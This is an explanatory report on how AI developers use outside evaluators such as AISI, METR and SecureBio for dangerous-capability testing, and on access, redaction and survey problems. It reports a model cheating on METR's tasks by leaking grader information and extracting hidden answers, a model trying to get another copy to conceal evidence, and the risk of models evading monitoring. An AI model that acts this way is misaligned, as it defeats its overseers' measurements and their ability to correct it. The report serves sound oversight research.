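# When AI developers rely on outside evaluators to judge dangerous capabilities

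## Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and who decides

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do severe harm or help a person do it. These tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and autonomous AI research, which is a model's ability to improve AI systems with little human help. Developers are the companies that train the most advanced models and decide whether to use or release them. They run these tests before a release and sometimes during training, and publish results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards.

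AI developers do some of the testing for dangerous capabilities themselves and leave some to government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial security firms. These outside evaluators may depend on the developer for money, future work or information, which could make their findings less reliable. Relying on them may also make the developer's own staff worse at judging dangerous capabilities.

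A test from late 2026 shows how the parties divide the work. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for safely testing attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says the range had no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than the small network the institute had been using in April. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 finished runs. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet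 its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the higher of the company's two danger levels.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI published its findings. In August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, confirmed the rating and announced the model's release that same day, with stronger protections. The order is less clear for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI announced the rating at the launch some days later, so AISI's findings could have reached the company before the announcement.

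### Four steps from test to decision

Getting from a worry about a model to a decision takes four steps: building a test, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do.

Building a test is hard because it can easily measure the wrong thing. A quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and miss the practical skills needed to make a weapon. A test can also be so easy that every model passes, or so hard that a dangerous model fails. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence authority, reviewed the design.

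Whoever runs the test has to give the model suitable tools, enough time and enough attempts, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a poor set-up. Evaluators call this elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its log of safety policy changes that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Omissions like these make a model look safer than it is. Mistakes can also make a model look more capable than it is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error in Zero Energy gave the model a head start.

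Interpreting a score means working out what it implies outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance in public use, because no security team was watching the simulated network and the institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Someone still has to judge how much a live defence team would have changed the results, and how long the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

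The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it, add protections or stop. That decision depends heavily on how the test results are interpreted. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a "High" rating before it deploys the model. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

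A developer can buy these steps separately. It can license test questions and have its own engineers run them, or hire a firm to build and run the tests and report the scores. It can also do all the testing itself and pay reviewers to check its reasoning. It could commit to following an outsider's verdict on whether to release a model, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make that decision themselves.

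### Buying a measurement and buying a judgement

Twelve break-ins in twelve runs is a measurement that another team should roughly reproduce with the same model and test range. Deciding whether the model is "Critical" requires judgement about what the threshold's wording means and how much evidence is enough to meet it.

OpenAI's threshold shows how wide the gap can be. A model meets it if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model also meets it if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. Zero Energy is relevant mostly to the second criterion. The models found their own way into a hardened network, but it was a single, simulated network.

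*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives other evidence on zero-days from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" class. Competent readers could disagree about whether these results on hard and elite challenges amount to exploiting flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and more precise scores would not settle the disagreement. OpenAI chose Critical in its September announcement, using language close to the zero-day part of that level's definition.

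Test scores sometimes can't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An evaluator can provide more tests in such cases, but the answer will depend largely on someone's judgment.

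In-house judgement is the ability of a developer's own staff to decide, and defend, what test results imply for building, using or releasing a model. A developer that buys scores from outside evaluators still has to exercise this judgement, but one that buys conclusions can publish "the model does not meet our threshold" even if none of its staff could explain why or would notice if the statement were wrong. The two purchases may look the same in a system card, which is one reason the number of outside tests is a poor measure of how dependent a developer has become.

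### Who holds the final decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions, and on who decides. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, a periodic account of its models' dangers. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, says the "CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with governance powers over the company, learn of the decision afterwards.

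The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Outsiders comment, and in some circumstances the policy requires their review, but they have no vote. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

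Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group also judges the risk that remains after safeguards and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The framework states that "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. These roles may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

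Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets out protocols for severe risks from the company's most capable models. In a companion document, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". A council drawn from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, sits alongside the forum. The company says on its web page about Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* work that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

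At all three companies, insiders formally make the final decision. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a chief executive who signs off on a conclusion that only a contractor understands has lost much of the ability to make that decision.

### Why developers use outsiders

Developers turn to outside evaluators in large part for their expertise. Few AI companies employ many people who have worked on weapons or run offensive hacking operations, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a developer may have no lawful way to build the test itself. The fullest account of the practice is *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. The paper uses the term "supplementation" for arrangements in which outside specialists design tests for a developer's internal use or provide extra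 help during busy periods.

Members also use outside assessors for what the Forum calls confirmation. The assessor re-runs the developer's tests, checks whether they measure what they should, or reviews all the reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe. When the purpose is robustness, the assessor uses its own methods instead of the developer's, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal would. A result deserves more confidence when different methods lead to it, and people outside the company have more reason to believe it when someone else has reproduced it.

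Developers also have a financial interest in the result. A finding of danger can delay a developer by months and lose it a good deal of revenue, and the people who would make that finding work for the developer. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for external reviewers with "reputational and other incentives making them likely to be candid". In its advice to the industry, Anthropic goes further and suggests that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Whether outside evaluators are free of self-interest depends on who funds them, and their funding varies a great deal.

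The Forum insists that outside assessments complement internal processes and do not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best. It also concedes that few organisations can do this work to a high standard. It argues that outside specialists let developers draw on expertise "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". This makes sense for budgeting, but it could leave a company with nobody who can tell a good biosecurity report from a bad one.

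### How much of the testing is external

AI developers still run most of their evaluations internally, though they could outsource them entirely in the future. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, roughly 350 (68%) were internal. The paper describes the publicly visible outside evaluation as thin, with the same organisations recurring across developers and some receiving funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

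The figure covers only what developers and evaluators disclose. It also gives a multiple-choice test that takes an afternoon the same weight as a cyber range that took five months to build. Outsiders could therefore supply a third of the entries but most of the evidence on the questions that matter, or much less than a third of it. The figure also doesn't show who interpreted the results.

As recently as 2024, the common complaint was that developers used outside evaluators too little, giving them late or shallow access to new models, or none at all. Much of that complaint is still valid. The worry that developers rely on outside evaluators too much is newer, and it is growing as outside evaluation becomes more common, partly because some governments have begun to require it by law.

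### Does reliance weaken in-house judgement?

The worry, in testable form, is that developers who rely on outside evaluators to judge some kind of danger become less able, over the following years, to judge it with their own staff.

Relying on outside evaluators could erode a developer's own expertise. People learn how tests mislead by building them, running them and making mistakes. If a company stops doing this, its staff lose practice, the best of them leave for places that still do the work, and eventually no one remains who could write a sensible specification for the contractor. But outside evaluation could also plausibly strengthen the developer's expertise. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication often exposes errors in the original testing and biases in its scoring, and staff who must defend their reasoning to a well-informed outsider will probably reason better.

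Evidence for the claim would include a developer losing its specialists in a field after contracting the work out, repeating an evaluator's conclusions without any reasoning of its own, or failing for months to notice a serious error in a test it had paid for. Evidence against it would include in-house ratings that came before outside results and held up, disagreements in which the developer gave technical reasons and turned out to be right, and internal testing that grew alongside external work. OpenAI's early rating of GPT-6 Astra is a small piece of evidence against the claim. The company reached a serious and unwelcome conclusion before AISI published, though the rating doesn't show how much OpenAI had relied on other outsiders.

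Developers tend to hire outside evaluators for the subjects they know least about, so weak in-house judgement may be a reason for hiring them rather than a result of it. Telling which is true requires comparing in-house judgement before and after the hiring, and frontier AI has only a few years of history. Finance, medicine, engineering and pollution control have relied on outside judges for decades, and some of their failures left detailed public records.

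Four questions make such different cases comparable:

1. Who chose the evaluator, and who paid? An evaluator that needs the client's next contract has a reason to find what the client hopes for.
2. What could the evaluator see? This is the matter of access: which versions of the model, which internal information, and how much time. An honest evaluator with a partial view can still reach a wrong conclusion.
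3. Did the client keep people able to challenge the result? The claim about in-house judgement stands or falls mainly on the answers to this.
4. Who answered for the conclusion? If the client points to the evaluator's report and the evaluator points to the limits of its contract, a judgement can reach the public with no one behind it.

For Zero Energy, the answers are fairly reassuring. AISI is part of a government department and does not depend on OpenAI's fees. It had access to the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, including one model before its release. OpenAI had put its own view of GPT-6 Astra on record in September and was responsible for defending the Critical rating.

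## METR's 2026 tests: what the evaluator could see and publish

METR is a non-profit that studies what AI models can do with little human help. Unlike AISI, it doesn't have the standing of a government body when it asks a company for access. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and it sees an unreleased model only when the developer agrees to show it. Because METR has been open about the terms it works under, its 2026 tests show how such terms affect what an evaluator can find and what the public gets to read.

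### One set of runs, three answers

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that never got through AISI's Zero Energy range. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions through an API, which let METR send prompts to the models while they stayed on OpenAI's computers. These were the final version and a "railfree" version, which had no external filters and no trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. METR's staff could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its Codex coding software.

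METR wanted to know the model's time horizon, a measure of how long a software task can be before the model starts to fail. The staff give a model tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, then fit a curve to the successes and failures. For a task that takes a person t hours, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is h, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 11 hours means the model should succeed about half the time on work that would take a person 11 hours. It does not measure how long the model itself runs.

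GPT-5.6 Sol spoiled the measurement by cheating, which METR detected at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, instead of doing the work. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

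METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data:

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The estimates differ so much because the long tasks largely determine the task length at which the success curve crosses 50%. Counting the cheating runs as failures puts that length at 11 hours, while counting them as successes puts it beyond the range of the data. Excluding them removes every result for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit of the interval rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

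None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering it didn't do. METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Although its own measurement was in doubt, METR wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI". Anyone can check the trend, but the scores came from the company under evaluation. If OpenAI had made a mistake in producing them or had shared an unrepresentative selection, METR's conclusion could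 have been wrong as a result.

OpenAI had evidence of its own, and METR needed it. This is almost the reverse of the worry that outside evaluation weakens in-house judgement, and it counts slightly in favour of OpenAI's in-house ability. But it also means that anyone who treats OpenAI's and METR's views as independent is counting some of the same evidence twice.

METR also relied on OpenAI to tell it about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found these reports somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches and reports crude misbehaviour would probably catch worse. But it added that later models might get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that an evaluator can't rule that out with a test before release, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

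### The right to review the report

METR did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post before publication. Both sides understood informally that the review was a check for confidential information. According to METR, the review did not change the post's conclusions, takeaways or tone, and METR could still publish anything that depended only on information now public.

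Formally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had made the same point about METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It described those tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, carried out under non-disclosure agreements, and said that nobody should consider the models "audited".

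A right of veto can matter even if nobody uses it, because the evaluator writes knowing who will read the draft. The public also sees only the reports that passed review. METR's account of a light review is credible, partly because METR volunteered the unflattering details, but no outsider could confirm it. The arrangement also leaves nobody fully answerable for the verdict, since METR said it was not acting as an overseer, yet OpenAI could point to an independent organisation that agreed with it.

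### A pilot without a veto

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different arrangement with four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared a wide range of non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

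The pilot assessed companies and their internal use of AI, and METR did not tie it to the release of any one model. One reason is that a model can do damage inside a company before customers see it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, has argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

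In return, METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the release of its information, so a company could read METR's private findings and then leave. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything that was not already public, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed with no note in the text.

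METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR says it did this because it needs strong working relationships with the companies, and that it stands by its conclusions.

Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend is good practice. It becomes a problem if weak claims are dropped only when they would embarrass someone, because the report then favours the companies even if every sentence in it is true. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a regulator, or a customer choosing between four developers, would want to know which of them manages the risk worst.

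### More access and less evidence in print

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic on one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

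The contract allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses both rights at the start. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The same terms covered METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR read a private version of Anthropic's report.

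METR now presents these two disclosure rights as part of its general approach to risk assessment. They improve on the spring pilot, when METR alone decided whether to mention a gap. In the autumn, it described every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers at least knew roughly where information was missing.

Parliament could not get the information missing from the report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

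According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. This makes the redactions more important, because other scientists might have interpreted the evidence differently but could not examine it.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued for publishing such evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that if an evaluator shares only a high-level judgement, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was any good. Published evidence lets other scientists check the evaluator's competence and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that commercial secrets make full transparency impossible.

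Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing what Anthropic removed. Letting a committee or regulator read the information confidentially would be less likely to help competitors than publishing it, so White's refusal is harder to justify on these grounds than the redactions.

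Anthropic widened METR's access while the assessment was still under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

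Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works at the company's desks and on its machines depends on it in the everyday sense, even if neither pays the other.

### How limited access hides a capability

Limited access, like a poor set-up, tends to make a model look safer than it is. A model may fail a dangerous task only because the testers had too few attempts, the wrong version or too little time.

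An evaluator who gets only a few attempts can miss a dangerous capability. If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of tries, ten tries will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). It takes around 60 tries to bring the chance of missing the capability below 5%. After release, users can make millions of attempts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that evaluators often share a single connection to a model with other testers, under a usage cap, so they run out of attempts before they can do large tests.

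Two tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, show how much an evaluator's findings depend on the version of the model it tests. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its external filter for biological content, but the models were still trained to refuse some requests. On a set of protein design tasks, the newer version refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to conclude anything from the few answers it got. Refusals also made it hard for two of its virology experts to find the limits of what the models knew about the experts' own fields.

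For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a railfree version as well as the safeguarded one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The safeguarded version refused the task, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with only the safeguarded version would have had no evidence that the capability existed.

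A refusal is some evidence of how the product will behave for customers, but safeguards are a separate layer that can fail. Once the model was available to a limited group, SecureBio found that it refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts with its safeguards on, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Time is the limit with the best public record. A list of testing periods compiled by the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who used Claude for the research and spot-checked it, includes the following:

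| Model | Released | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These cases don't form a steady trend, and they may not be typical, because many system cards give no duration. Still, every period except GPT-5's is a small fraction of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

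Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it judged that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic had given it a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision and reasoning in the system card, as miclchen records.

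Apollo's decision was responsible. A less careful evaluator could have run its usual tests and reported finding no problem, which many readers would have taken as a sign of safety. But Anthropic released the model on schedule without the assessment, so the lack of a finding had little effect on the company. Anthropic also found it increasingly hard to rule out that this model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and AISI had only three working days with it.

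### A scale for access

Phrases like "early access" and "deep access" are vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses more exact terms, dividing access into the model itself, information about it, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals. Evaluators might see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which give a more accurate estimate of how often it would succeed than counting a few successes. Or they might train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its internal activity as it works, so evaluators can look directly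 for hidden behaviour.

The information covers training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. At the minimal level, an evaluator may get little more than a yes or no. In an earlier evaluation, for example, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At the fullest level, the evaluator reads complete internal reports and transcripts and can check whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model's abilities or a bad test.

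Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for minor updates or low-risk models. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

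On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol looks modest. Charnock and colleagues class both railfree models and raw chains of thought as black-box access. METR got about the best black-box access there is, but none of the access it listed would let its staff retrain the model or examine its internals.

More of one kind of access can't fully replace another. Extra weeks of prompting are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger that white-box methods might find, and an evaluator with only three days to read can make little use of a large set of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues do think one kind of access can partly make up for another. For instance, a company that can't give an evaluator more time could provide word probabilities, so the evaluator needs fewer runs.

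### Why developers hold back, and what might help

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its design. Evaluators who serve several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Records of which prompts defeat a safeguard would help criminals, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. A company may also fear that reports of alarming behaviour will damage its reputation, but from the public's point of view that is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

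The security concern is plausible. METR's *Updates* page records two incidents in 2026: attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and later attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Staff time is scarce too. Company staff have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a launch, when they are busiest. Longer tests can delay a release, and the model may change so much during testing that the evaluator ends up testing a version the company never releases.

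Most of the remedies Charnock and colleagues propose come from other industries. Evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface, so the model never leaves the developer's servers. Companies can issue temporary accounts that expire automatically, log everything an evaluator opens, and keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. A dedicated contact and standard terms would save staff time. Secure computing environments that hide a model's details from the evaluator could allow deeper testing, but they are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use.

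METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. That doesn't quite follow, because volunteering for a week of black-box testing shows only that a company finds that much testing worthwhile. These remedies also protect secrets while the evaluator works, but they do much less for readers of the report, who may learn what the evaluator concluded but very little about why, as happened with METR's autumn work at Anthropic.

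### Access as a favour

Evaluators depend on developers for access. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, which reported that he attributed short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. METR's account of its pilot supports his view. In it, METR gives working relationships as the reason for both the silent exit and its restraint over redactions.

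Evaluators can still act independently despite this dependence. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, though reassurance would have been easier, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's thresholds in its November review of Anthropic's risk report. The need for a developer's goodwill seems to have more influence on the terms of a test than on the findings, including how long the test lasts, which details are left out and whether the company can quietly withdraw. METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs the developer's permission to see the next model.

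## Anthropic's risk report and the outside review of it

METR gathered evidence and drew its own conclusions for its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and on four companies' internal models. For Anthropic, it instead critiques a written argument in which the company's staff explain why they think a risk is low. This lets an outsider assess the company's own judgement.

### Why Anthropic rated the risk "very low"

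Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first the company published under version 3 of its scaling policy. One of the four risks it covers is that AI could automate research and development. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, and models with dangerous goals could do great harm if they ran the research. Automating AI research itself could also make many other risks arrive sooner.

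The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. It argues that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field, so it uses AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as energy or weapons development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, and would remain so even if every developer had similar models and practices.

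Anthropic's tests gave this argument little support. On one internal set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 did about as well as the tasks could measure. On another, Anthropic could have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic still thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all of the company's research.

Most of Anthropic's tests had reached their limit, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act). According to the report, none of the 16 thought this was more likely than not. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

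Surveying staff is reasonable when no useful tests remain, because staff see the model fail at real work. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the survey, and this one was not designed well enough to support it.

### Problems with the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) points out that the most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%, but only the 1% estimates would support a rating of "very low". METR therefore recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

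Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a more worrying answer. In March, METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that three had said the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months and two had said it could already do so. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

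One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed the miscount among the significant issues in its original review. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

Anthropic's choice of whom to contact matters more than the miscount. It followed up only with people whose answers implied danger, so any reassuring answers based on a misreading of the question stayed in the count. METR rated the follow-ups a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. That rating seems too lenient, since the follow-ups reduced the number of worrying answers from five out of 16 to none.

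The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff learned from the survey that it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, a level that called for stricter protections. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could estimate a model's abilities accurately, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of surveys about how AI affects people's work.

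### Faster research without full automation

Anthropic's argument also neglected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. METR argued that if a model wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose which questions to pursue, it could still greatly speed up AI progress and create the risks that Anthropic had described.

Anthropic's own threshold covers models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the threshold, but its report argued mainly against full automation. Its evidence on speed was a low-confidence estimate that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. In the staff survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 made people 100% more productive. Both estimates could be true, because a shortage of computing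 power can hold back research even when each researcher gets more done. But Anthropic needed to explain why it didn't expect a dramatic acceleration.

The July version of Anthropic's policy sets a measurable threshold. Anthropic will consider it met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

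This definition addresses the gap METR identified, although Anthropic may have adopted it for other reasons. The gap soon became important. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

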